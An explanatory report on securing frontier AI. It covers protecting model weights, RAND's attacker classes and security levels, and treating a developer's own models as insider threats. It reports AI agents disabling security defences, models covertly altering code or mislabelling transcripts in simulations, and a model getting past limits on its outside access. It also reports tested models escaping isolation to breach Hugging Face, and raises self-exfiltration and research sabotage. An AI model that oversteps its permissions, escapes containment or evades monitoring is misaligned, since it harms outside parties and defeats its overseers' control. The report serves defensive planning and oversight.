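# Governing, securing and planning for AI models that could themselves cause harm

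## What has to be protected, and from whom

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in existence. Frontier models are general-purpose, so one model can write software, summarise scientific papers and operate a computer. These abilities make a model worth stealing or misusing. Companies also let models run commands and use other software with little supervision, so a model can cause damage that nobody asked for. Anyone planning against these threats has to know what a model consists of, where it is kept and who has access to it.

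### What a frontier model consists of

A trained model is stored as a very large set of numbers in computer files. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is called its weight, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an international review of the evidence on AI risks, estimates that the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison, and whoever holds a copy can run the model and alter it by further training. Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights or other secrets out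 of a developer's systems, whether by a person or by a model.

Weights do nothing until someone loads them onto chips and sends them input. Most people send input through a chat page, while other companies' software sends it through an application programming interface (API), a channel that accepts requests and returns answers. Developers usually add filters that block harmful requests or replies, and keep records of who asked for what. They may also add "scaffolding", software that lets the model plan, keep notes, browse the web and use other programs. A model with such scaffolding is called an agent.

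Some developers train models on their own computers, and others rent computers, which puts the weights on another company's hardware. Training has two main stages. Pre-training on an enormous collection of text, images or sound produces a base model, and post-training shapes that model for use, for instance by rewarding good answers. The developer can then deploy the model internally, meaning its own staff and software use it, whether or not the public can. To release the model, the developer can keep the weights and offer access through an interface, or publish them for anyone to download, run and modify, which makes the model open-weight. Internal use is the hardest stage for outsiders to observe, and Bengio and colleagues count it among the main gaps in public knowledge.

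Others can copy some of a model's abilities even if its weights stay private. They can do this by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs, and an ordinary customer can collect those outputs. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model, according to Bengio and colleagues. The method needs a stronger model to learn from, so it spreads existing capabilities without advancing the frontier.

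### Three routes to harm

Someone may steal the model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society, who consistently reported that foreign states were targeting American AI capabilities. Some of its writers disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, and the specialists' reports don't prove that any particular theft occurred. But the motive for theft is clear, since a thief gets the product of a vast investment and can use it without anyone watching.

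An authorised user may misuse the model, for example to find a way into someone's network or to get help with a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their cyber operations.

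The model may also act beyond its authority. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which agents given harmless tasks exploited vulnerabilities or disabled security defences when they met an obstacle, without any malicious instruction. The extreme case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot readily stop it. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this, but their evidence ends before December 2025 and predates the incidents of mid-2026.

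These routes can overlap. An outsider may manipulate an AI agent that already works inside a company, and so act through its valid credentials. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) considers that "a rogue human or AI" might make an unauthorised copy of the weights, so the thief could be the model itself.

### What ordinary software security covers

Software security works best against theft, because weights are data, and keeping data from people who have no right to it is a familiar problem. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, publishes a catalogue of more than 1,000 security controls. One of them, least privilege, gives each user and each program only the access that its task requires. For weights, that means very few people can read the files. Theft is still hard to prevent, partly because the weights have to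 be on working chips whenever anyone uses the model. Gekker and colleagues also think that no company can handle state attackers alone. The research organisation RAND grades protection from SL1, which is enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, which would plausibly stop top-priority state operations.

Someone who misuses an AI model already has an account and has passed the checks on who they are and what they may open. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) observed in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that many attacks on AI models need only the public interface. The damage then happens elsewhere, on a victim's network or in a laboratory. Developers can filter answers, watch for suspicious patterns of use, and offer vetted access, which limits a capability to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Ordinary security supplies parts of this, such as logging and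 identity checks, but it helps little in judging whether an answer about virology is safe to give.

Several standard engineering practices are hard to apply to a model that oversteps its authority. Engineers find flaws in ordinary software by scanning its code. Ee and colleagues point out that scanning an AI system's code would find mistakes in the training algorithm but reveal nothing about the resulting model. Aviation engineers also trace every safety requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement, so that the software contains no unwanted functions. This works only if people can read the code, and they can't read a model's weights that way.

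Conventional permission schemes also suit AI agents badly. Gekker and colleagues note that these schemes are designed for either many users with narrow permissions or a few trusted people with broad ones, whereas an agent may combine broad permissions with machine speed and thousands of parallel copies. Requiring approval from two people works because they seldom make the same mistake. Two agents with similar training probably share blind spots, and the same manipulation may fool both. Sending every request to a human restores independent judgement, at least until the reviewer tires and starts approving requests without checking them.

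*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an "agentic insider threat", an agent that training has left with a subtly wrong version of its organisation's goals and that behaves well in tests but misbehaves in use. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, so detection must shift to monitoring. This conclusion follows from the definition, which assumes that the agent passes the tests, and does not show that any real model fits it. But there is some evidence for the concern, since Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

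Ordinary security still helps against a model. A model has no body, so it cannot plug in a USB stick or follow an employee through a locked door. Containment, which limits the systems and networks a model can reach, does not rely on the model behaving well. Gekker and colleagues propose network equipment with a mathematical proof that no agent can upload more than a set amount of data. Such a proof would also hold against a human thief, though it covers only properties that someone has managed to define.

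### Governance, security and resilience

Governance determines who may approve a training run, a release or a shutdown, and on what evidence. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework or a law calls for stronger safeguards. A developer can also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

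Security means preventing unauthorised access to the model and preventing the model from escaping its limits. Resilience is the ability of organisations and societies to absorb, limit and recover from harm when prevention fails. Bengio and colleagues give stronger critical infrastructure and tools that detect AI-generated content as examples.

Engineers in other dangerous fields rely on several layers of defence because they have seen single layers fail. Ee and colleagues recall the American bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One began its detonation sequence. Three of its four safety mechanisms were useless by then, and a low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. But extra layers help only if they do not all fail together. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, one tsunami knocked out the external power lines, the emergency generators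 and several backup batteries. Someone who steals a model's weights similarly escapes the filters, user checks and monitoring all at once, because those stay on the developer's servers.

### One model from plan to release

Suppose a company plans a model called Heron. Ee and colleagues divided the development of a frontier model into six phases. The Heron example can use those phases, plus a separate one for internal use.

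The company first decides whether to build Heron at all, and which later test results would stop the project. Outside experts review the safety plan. If they find it inadequate, the company can narrow Heron's intended uses or drop the project, which costs little at this stage. The company then decides what training data to leave out. It removes research on making pathogens more dangerous and checks that nobody has tampered with the rest. Filtering the data is worthwhile because removing knowledge from a trained model is very hard. Heron may still infer some of what the company removed, so the company relies on later post-training and output filters as a fallback.

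Training produces the model's weights, which someone could steal, so the company has to decide who may access them. It trains Heron on a secured cluster of computers and gives access to very few people. If a copy leaks anyway, nobody can get it back, and the company can only warn governments and likely targets so that they can prepare.

The next step is to decide whether Heron has crossed a capability threshold. Testers inside and outside the company try to make it behave harmfully. If the results are bad, the company trains Heron further and tests it again. If that does not help, the company delays the model and tells others who may need to develop countermeasures.

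Suppose Heron passes, and the company's engineers want it to write code and run experiments. Someone must decide which systems it may change without asking. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving each agent a short-lived identity with permissions for a single task, so that it does not inherit all of its user's permissions. Monitors record what Heron does, and if it strays from its task, they revoke its permissions, halt it and undo its changes. That may not be enough if Heron sabotages the company's own AI research. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* lists such sabotage among the threats from internal models, and if it goes unnoticed, it could carry over into whatever the company builds next.

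The company first releases Heron to a few trusted customers, then decides whether to widen access and whether to publish the weights. While it keeps the weights, it can filter answers, vet users and watch for misuse. As fallbacks, which Ee and colleagues call deployment corrections, it can block particular users, limit how often they send requests, remove a feature, forbid a use, or shut Heron down. These all depend on the company controlling every copy. Once it publishes the weights, the fallback is everyone else's resilience to harm.

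### How cybersecurity frameworks came to AI

That life cycle comes from an early attempt, in October 2023, to apply cybersecurity's planning methods to frontier AI. Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found nuclear power a poor model. Reactors come in a few well-known designs, fail in a few well-known ways and can return to a safe state by shutting down, whereas software and its attackers change constantly. They borrowed three of cybersecurity's ways of organising a defence.

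The method they thought most ready for use groups activities by function. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework had five functions at the time (identify, protect, detect, respond, recover), and its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 has four (govern, map, measure, manage). A developer would choose the most important activities under these headings and support each with several independent measures. Sound oversight and insider security help against unforeseen threats. However, a list of functions does not show whether a particular attacker would get through.

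Planning by life cycle assigns safety work to each phase of development. Microsoft made such a scheme mandatory for its programmers in the early 2000s. Fixing problems early costs less, and Ee and colleagues complained that proposals for AI leaned heavily towards testing and fixing at the end. But a company that plans this way looks mainly at its own steps and can easily miss what outsiders do with its model. Soon after OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, for example, outside programmers were using it to build autonomous agents.

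Planning by threat starts from what attackers do. ATT&CK, a database run by the American non-profit MITRE, lists 14 attacker goals and more than 300 techniques for reaching them. In a 2020 survey of 325 enterprises, 81% used it, but only 57% of respondents found it helpful for spotting gaps in their security tools. MITRE's counterpart for machine learning, ATLAS, dealt almost entirely with attacks on AI systems. Ee and colleagues wanted a second catalogue for attacks that use AI systems against others. They called the existing half "effect on model" and the new half "effect on world". They mentioned AI systems acting autonomously, but treated them as a subset of malicious actors.

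In December 2025, NIST published a draft profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), written with staff from MITRE. Its three focus areas, as NIST describes them, are securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and thwarting attacks that use AI. The profile has no separate heading for models that turn against their own operator, but the agenda by Gekker and colleagues does. There, threat modelling of AI systems that attack their host infrastructure ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. The ranking rests on scores from 14 workshop participants and seven further experts, so the exact place means little, but the subject had moved from an aside in 2023 to a field of work.

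### The rival views

People who accept that all three routes are real still disagree about where to put the effort. Some would secure the weights first, since theft undoes almost every other safeguard. Others distrust the model itself and would treat it like a possible spy on the staff, with narrow permissions and constant monitoring. Those who think a capability is useful to legitimate users but dangerous if misused favor vetting users.

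Advocates of open weights object that access controls and vetting leave most defenders without tools that attackers will eventually obtain. Their critics answer that nobody can recall a model once it is published. Another group expects every kind of prevention to fail sometimes and would rather spend on resilience: sturdier infrastructure, faster repair, and institutions that can respond to unfamiliar attacks. Others would delay development or release until safeguards are ready, though the drawbacks of delay depend a good deal on whether competitors also wait.

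## Securing model weights against theft

### Why start with the weights

The strongest argument for securing the weights first is that theft defeats almost every other safeguard at once, and the developer cannot undo it. The developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's machines, and the thief can retrain that copy until it stops refusing harmful requests.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compared the cost of training a model with the cost of running a stolen one. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and it also required data and research skill. A thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. RAND estimated the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the pieces of words that a language model processes), or about 750 words. Citing press reports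 about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024, RAND said that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly.

Weights are also easier to protect than the other ingredients of a model. They take up terabytes of storage, so moving them is hard to hide. Most people who work with a model never need direct access to its weights, because they can send it questions and get answers through software. A model's architecture, by contrast, is short enough for an engineer to remember, and many engineers need to know it. Training data often comes from public websites, so the developer never had exclusive control of it.

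The argument is weaker when the thief keeps the copy private. An intelligence service that steals a model has little reason to share it, so the developer's filters still restrain everyone else. Weight security also does not stop customers from misusing the model through an ordinary account, and it is pointless once the developer has published the weights. It does help against a model that tries to escape. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that defences against foreign spies overlap substantially with defences against a model that copies itself out, though their draft contains no measures specific to such a model.

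### Five classes of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They classed attackers by the resources behind a single operation, regardless of motive. The classes run from OC1 to OC5 (OC means "operational capacity"), and each has a security level that should stop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, uses the same definitions.

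| Class | Resources for one operation | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone; skilled groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
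| OC4 | 100 specialists in several fields, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure behind them | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists who are years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

The budget grows a hundredfold between OC2 and OC3, and again between OC4 and OC5. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so they could target an AI company even if it is not a top priority.

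OC3 covers both crime syndicates, which have skills and equipment but start outside the company, and senior researchers, who may have little hacking skill but already have access. RAND grouped them because stopping either takes a similar investment. The measures only partly overlap, so a company that wants SL3 has to adopt both sets.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. RAND included a vector if there was evidence of its real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified that it had been used secretly.

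The vectors fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary computer break-ins: running unauthorised code (four vectors), misusing someone's credentials (four), undermining the access control system (four), and bypassing it, for instance by finding a less protected copy (three). A fifth contains five vectors specific to AI, including distillation and tampering with machine-learning software before the developer installs it.

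The other four categories go beyond ordinary hacking. Attackers can eavesdrop on networks or read signals that equipment leaks (three vectors), get physical access to machines (seven, up to armed break-in and military takeover), compromise a supplier (three), or use insiders, through bribery, extortion or planting a job candidate (five). Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, because a bribed engineer can steal the weights even if the company's software is flawless.

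The experts then scored the feasibility of each vector from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each class of attacker. They assumed the victim was an average technology company with only commonly available security. In a press release about the study, RAND (2024) illustrated the scores by saying that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance.

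These are the chances of completing one useful step in one operation, not of stealing the model. They also understate the danger from repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 89%.

A defence against a vector belongs in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. For example, if a vector scores 1 for the first three classes, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, the defence against it belongs in SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors follow this pattern, with a score of 1 up to OC3 and a higher score for states. A company that has planned only for criminals and disloyal staff may never have considered these eight.

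Besides applying the rule, RAND's researchers considered how measures interact and how many independent layers a system needs, and they revised the lists with the experts. The scores are rough. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and some gave only verbal feedback. Their views converged for the first three classes but diverged for state attackers, whose operations rarely become public. RAND suspects that its scores are too low for those attackers, partly because a state that has already built its tools can reuse them cheaply.

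### The five security levels

SL1 consists largely of using standard products properly, with prompt software updates, multifactor authentication and access logs. SL2 applies good practice across the whole organisation. A company at SL2 keeps weights only on servers, tracks the copies, holds the encryption keys in a dedicated system and hires outsiders to test its defences. SL2 is designed on the assumption that no employee is an attacker, and RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks remaining at that level.

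SL3 is designed for an attacker who already has some unexpected access. The company restricts how people interact with the weights, monitors those interactions, sets traps for intruders and maintains two independent layers of security. At SL4, the company stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points and builds the protections into specialised hardware. It needs four independent layers because a state may hold many "zero-days" (software flaws still unknown to the manufacturer).

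SL5 requires eight layers of security. Except when a model is serving customers, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, and someone supervises everyone who enters. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could achieve SL5 yet and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. Above that, they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are therefore informed judgements about what would work. RAND also defines SL5 cautiously, requiring only a plausible claim that the system stops most top-priority operations.

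### From benchmarks to standards

RAND offered its 2024 lists as information for security teams, not as a standard. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, goes further for the middle level. It proposes 262 controls, adapted from NIST's catalogue, to protect weights against organised crime and insiders. The controls address 31 high-feasibility attack vectors, which roughly matches the 2024 scores, where at most 30 of the 38 vectors were within reach of such attackers.

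RAND designed the controls so that a company can introduce them in stages over six to 12 months. That period is a target, and a company with poor basic security could well take longer. But even 12 months is short compared with the years SL5 would take, so the difficulty of reaching SL5 is no reason to put off SL3.

The SL5 standard is a preliminary draft from March 2026. Its publisher, the SL5 Task Force, is a non-profit effort that began in March 2025 and brings together security engineers from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The draft adds instructions to NIST controls in ten families and covers only measures with long lead times. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They thank Anthropic's deputy head of information security and his counterpart at OpenAI for their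 contributions, but note that this does not imply endorsement.

Its design has two levels of isolation. An SL5 network connects the company's secure sites and has no link to any outside network. This network contains "weight enclaves", which hold every system that reads the weights directly, including those for training and running the model. Each enclave occupies a single site.

Buildings come first because a company cannot easily add the protection later. The draft borrows from American government rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier without ordinary windows, and shielding stops radio signals from leaking out. Paired doors prevent anyone from following an authorised person inside. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, and all equipment must use cables.

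Getting new security features into chips takes years, because manufacturers settle these features early in the design. An AI company that asks for a feature after that point has to wait for another generation of chips. Staffing also takes a long time, because the company has to recruit people for the most sensitive posts, investigate them thoroughly and set up continuous monitoring that complies with employment law. If it starts when a dangerous model is already running, spending more money cannot make up for the lost time.

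### How the main measures work

In 2024, RAND recommended that companies prioritise several measures, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, running insider-threat programmes and using confidential computing. None was widely used at the time, but RAND judged all of them feasible within a year.

Each extra copy of the weights gives a thief another target, and the weights are only as secure as the least protected copy. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. Fewer people should also have direct access. Researchers can still use the model through a narrow software interface that returns answers but does not let them download the weights. That interface should contain as little code as possible, since any part of it may have a flaw.

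Under **two-person authorisation**, no employee can export weights or use the keys that protect them without a second person's approval. Software can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person holds all of it. Thiergart and colleagues require at least one of the two to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. This protects against an employee who has taken a bribe or is being blackmailed. Two people can still collude, so NIST advises companies to consider rotating these duties.

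**Limits on outgoing data.** Weights are large and answers are small, so a developer can slow a theft enormously without blocking normal work. The shortest time in which a thief can copy a model out is:

time = size of the model ÷ rate at which data can leave

A thief could copy a 1-terabyte model in about 28 hours, less than a weekend, at 10 megabytes a second. At 100 kilobytes a second, it would take about 116 days. Both figures assume that the thief uses the whole connection. Using only a tenth of the slower connection to stay hidden would take more than three years.

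English text takes roughly six bytes a word, so a limit of 100 kilobytes a second still allows about 17,000 words a second. That is plenty for most research teams but far too little for a popular public service. A million customers who each receive ten words a second need 60 megabytes a second, and an attacker could send the model out through that connection in under five hours.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, others ineffective and very disruptive. Both views may be right for different systems, since the arithmetic supports limits on internal models much more than on models with millions of users.

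Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. They suggest saving capacity by processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need. They acknowledge that the method fails if the necessary outputs are not much smaller than the model. A thief might also accept a compressed copy. Storing each weight with a quarter of the digits would cut the time needed to steal the model from 116 days to 29, but would make the copy somewhat worse. The developer therefore has to base the limit on the smallest copy worth stealing.

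**Approved-software lists.** A weight enclave runs only programs that the company has tested and digitally signed. The signature lets the computer check that nobody has altered the program since. Thiergart and colleagues forbid interactive coding inside the enclaves. That rule would make research very slow, so they let people and AI models run less thoroughly checked experiments elsewhere on the SL5 network, in confined machines that cannot access the weights.

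Even when every program is approved, a series of individually harmless operations may together carry data out. Thiergart and colleagues find that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. One remedy is to merge the operations into larger routines and verify each routine as a whole, but this adds complexity for the company's engineers.

**Confidential computing.** Encryption protects weights in storage and on the way to a chip. The chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and someone who controls the surrounding computer may then be able to read them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read. The chip also proves which software it is running before it receives the weights, which is called attestation.

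RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this technology was the strategic next step but did not consider it ready for everyday use. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the protection depends partly on the host computer's main processor, and commercial products do not claim to resist physical attacks. A spy with access to the building could therefore get around the protection, even though it works well against remote hackers.

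**Insider programmes** bring together security, legal and personnel staff to look for signs that an employee has become a risk, and to suspend the employee's access if they find any. The draft SL5 standard sorts posts into five levels of sensitivity. People in the least sensitive posts undergo basic checks. For the most sensitive posts, investigators interview the candidate and referees, and the company monitors the postholder's work intensively. Only people at the top level may enter secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be there at all times.

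A private company cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest feasible private substitute for a government clearance, but leave open whether it is enough for SL5. These limits make two-person authorisation and the cap on outgoing data more important, because both still work when vetting misses someone.

### Why algorithmic secrets are harder to protect

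A rival may not need the weights if it can learn how to build a similar model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such insights halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. Stolen techniques could therefore save a rival years of work.

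Someone stealing techniques may need to take very little, because some insights fit into a few sentences. Workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A cap on outgoing data would not stop such a leak. Insights also exist in many places, such as code, documents, slides and researchers' memories, so a company cannot protect them by securing a single location.

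Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors. Six are specific to insights and include former employees, people who coax information out of staff, and people who read a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit some vectors, because these depend on the defender's mistakes and take little technical skill. They worried most about leaks through people. For example, an employee can give away a method in a conference talk without realising it was valuable.

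The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people know a whole method. Compartmentalisation hinders research more than weight security does, because scientists improve ideas by discussing them. At the two highest levels, a company may have to restrict researchers' travel and communication and make them work in shielded rooms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights.

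Stolen weights are worth more to some thieves than stolen training methods, because weights provide a working model immediately, while a method is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and engineers. But a well-equipped state might value a method more, since it can improve every later model. However, some methods lose their value within weeks because another laboratory discovers them independently. Securing the weights is still a sensible starting point, particularly since they can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

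### Productivity and cost

Strict security slows researchers down. RAND's experts disagreed particularly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless that number fell drastically, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Narrow interfaces address part of this objection well, because they let many people use a model without being able to copy it. They help less with research that examines or changes the weights themselves.

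Companies may want to train one model in several geographically separate data centres at once, which is a harder case because the centres have to exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft SL5 standard, any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the data limit has to travel on encrypted disks or similar media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make distributed training infeasible. They mention a speculative method that would exchange updates once a day, and ask others for better ideas.

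A company also cannot sell a model to the public from a network with no outside connections. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to matter less as more of frontier models' value comes from doing AI research inside the company. If they are wrong, SL5 would cost a developer much of the revenue from its best model. RAND recommends developing secure hardware modules that could serve customers without exposing the weights, but this is still a research task.

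Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's 2024 study, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo does not expect the market to pay for them, because a company bears only part of the harm when someone steals or sabotages its model, and may fall behind if it spends heavily on security while its rivals do not. As evidence, Nevo cites the safety frameworks in force at the time. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI made no commitment to concrete security measures even for models that would make chemical or biological terrorism more likely.

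Nevo proposes preparing for SL5 without requiring it yet. Governments and companies would develop the tools and build small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. They could then raise security quickly if a model proved strategically important. This would cost less than full SL5 and would not slow anyone down at first.

Preparing for SL5 doesn't protect a model's weights until a company activates it. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the SL5 Task Force, sets a goal of activating SL5 within three to six months of a decision to do so, but a thief with a fast connection needs only days to steal the weights. The plan therefore works best if companies decide before they train the model, which requires them to predict how dangerous it will be. A developer could also delay training until the protection is ready, if competition allows it.

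### Reliance on the state

A company that wants to stop the most capable states from stealing its model weights probably needs help from one of them. Governments have legal powers to investigate staff, access to stronger encryption equipment and secret knowledge of how other states attack. Nevo wants American agencies to run mock attacks on AI companies' systems every quarter, using methods that commercial testers cannot copy. The government would own the most secure data centres, and public-private partnerships would run them.

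This is not an objection to the lower levels, since RAND designed SL3 for companies to reach by themselves. The objection is stronger at SL5. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, but RAND also warns that a company will find its weights much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. Government ownership of the buildings would protect the weights from foreign spies but give one government physical control over them. Whether it should have that control is not a question of security engineering, so the arrangement would also need legal limits.

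### Attackers who use AI

RAND defined its attacker classes by how many people and how much money an operation has. If AI models do some of the specialists' work, a small criminal group could attack with the skill of a larger one, and a security level that once stopped it might no longer be enough. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who have to test and approve a tool before installing it on important systems. RAND's feasibility scores date from 2024, and RAND warned that some could change substantially.

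Defenders can also use AI, for example to check large amounts of code for flaws or rewrite old programs in safer forms. Nevo proposes that the American government fund this work, along with mathematical proofs that critical software behaves as intended. How much this helps depends on whether companies install the repairs before attackers find the same flaws.

Developers who expect AI to strengthen attackers have good reason to favour physical limits, fewer copies of the weights and less software over measures that rely on detecting the intruder. An alarm that looks for unusual behaviour may miss an AI-assisted attacker who imitates normal work, whereas a hardware limit of 100 kilobytes a second stays the same however clever the attacker is, provided that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

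They may not have much time to make that change. Thiergart and colleagues are aiming for 2028 or 2029, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The SL5 Task Force thinks that, without a change of course, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The models most worth stealing would then have weaker protection at first.

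## Treating a developer's own models as a possible insider threat

A company that automates its AI research has to give its models much of the access a research engineer has, including access to the code, the computing cluster and credentials for the systems that train the next model. Defences against outside thieves do little to stop a model that already has this access. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic's own model, Claude, writes over 80% of the company's code.

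### The comparison with an employee

Employers limit what engineers can change, keep logs and have colleagues review important work, even without evidence that any engineer is dishonest. They check more closely when someone in that job could do more damage. The same argument applies to a model if it has similar access and nobody can rule out that it will misuse that access.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* sorts evidence about the risk from a model by means, motive and opportunity. Means are the model's abilities, such as skill at research or covert reasoning. Evidence of motive comes from tests that tempt a model to misbehave and from records of past misbehaviour. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and on who is watching. Harm requires all three, so a company can reduce the risk by removing any one. Opportunity is the easiest to remove, because the company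 sets the permissions but has to infer motives from behaviour.

Some evidence on motive comes from Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic and other institutions, who ran frontier models as agents in high-stakes simulations. Some models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The scenarios were artificial, so they are weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary work.

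OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from internal use. OpenAI told an unreleased model to share some results only inside the company, but the public benchmark it was working on told participants to post results on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, getting past the limits on its outside access to do so. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI's tests before internal use had missed this kind of behaviour, but the company noticed it while monitoring a small deployment. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and later restored limited use. The model was more like an overzealous employee than a spy, so screening for malice would not have caught it.

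Models differ from human insiders in some ways. A developer can record everything a model does and rerun the same situation many times, which employees would not accept. But the prospect of dismissal or prison does not deter a model, and a flaw in one copy is present in every other copy.

People can also misuse a model's abilities by instructing it. In October 2026, American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites a court filing alleging that he used an AI tool meant for staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. A charge is not a conviction, but the alleged method would work without the model misbehaving, as long as it searches well and has broad access.

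### Why the unreleased models matter most

Developers usually use their strongest models internally before anyone else can. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it and giving it to a few cybersecurity partners. Few outsiders can test a model during this period, and some models never reach the public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* predicts that the gap between internal use and release will widen if companies hold back models that speed up AI research to avoid helping competitors.

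Staff also work with helpful-only models, versions without the safeguards that make the public model refuse harmful requests. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards when the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that this was like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not aboard.

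An internal model could also sabotage research without leaving the building, by altering experimental code, burying inconvenient results or steering researchers towards dead ends.

However, a released model has far more users and so far more chances to cause harm. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* also says that an internal model is no easier to steal than a public one, and may be harder. The case for extra protection therefore depends on how much damage one misuse or failure could do, and is strongest for a model with both unusual abilities and access to research systems.

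### Differential security

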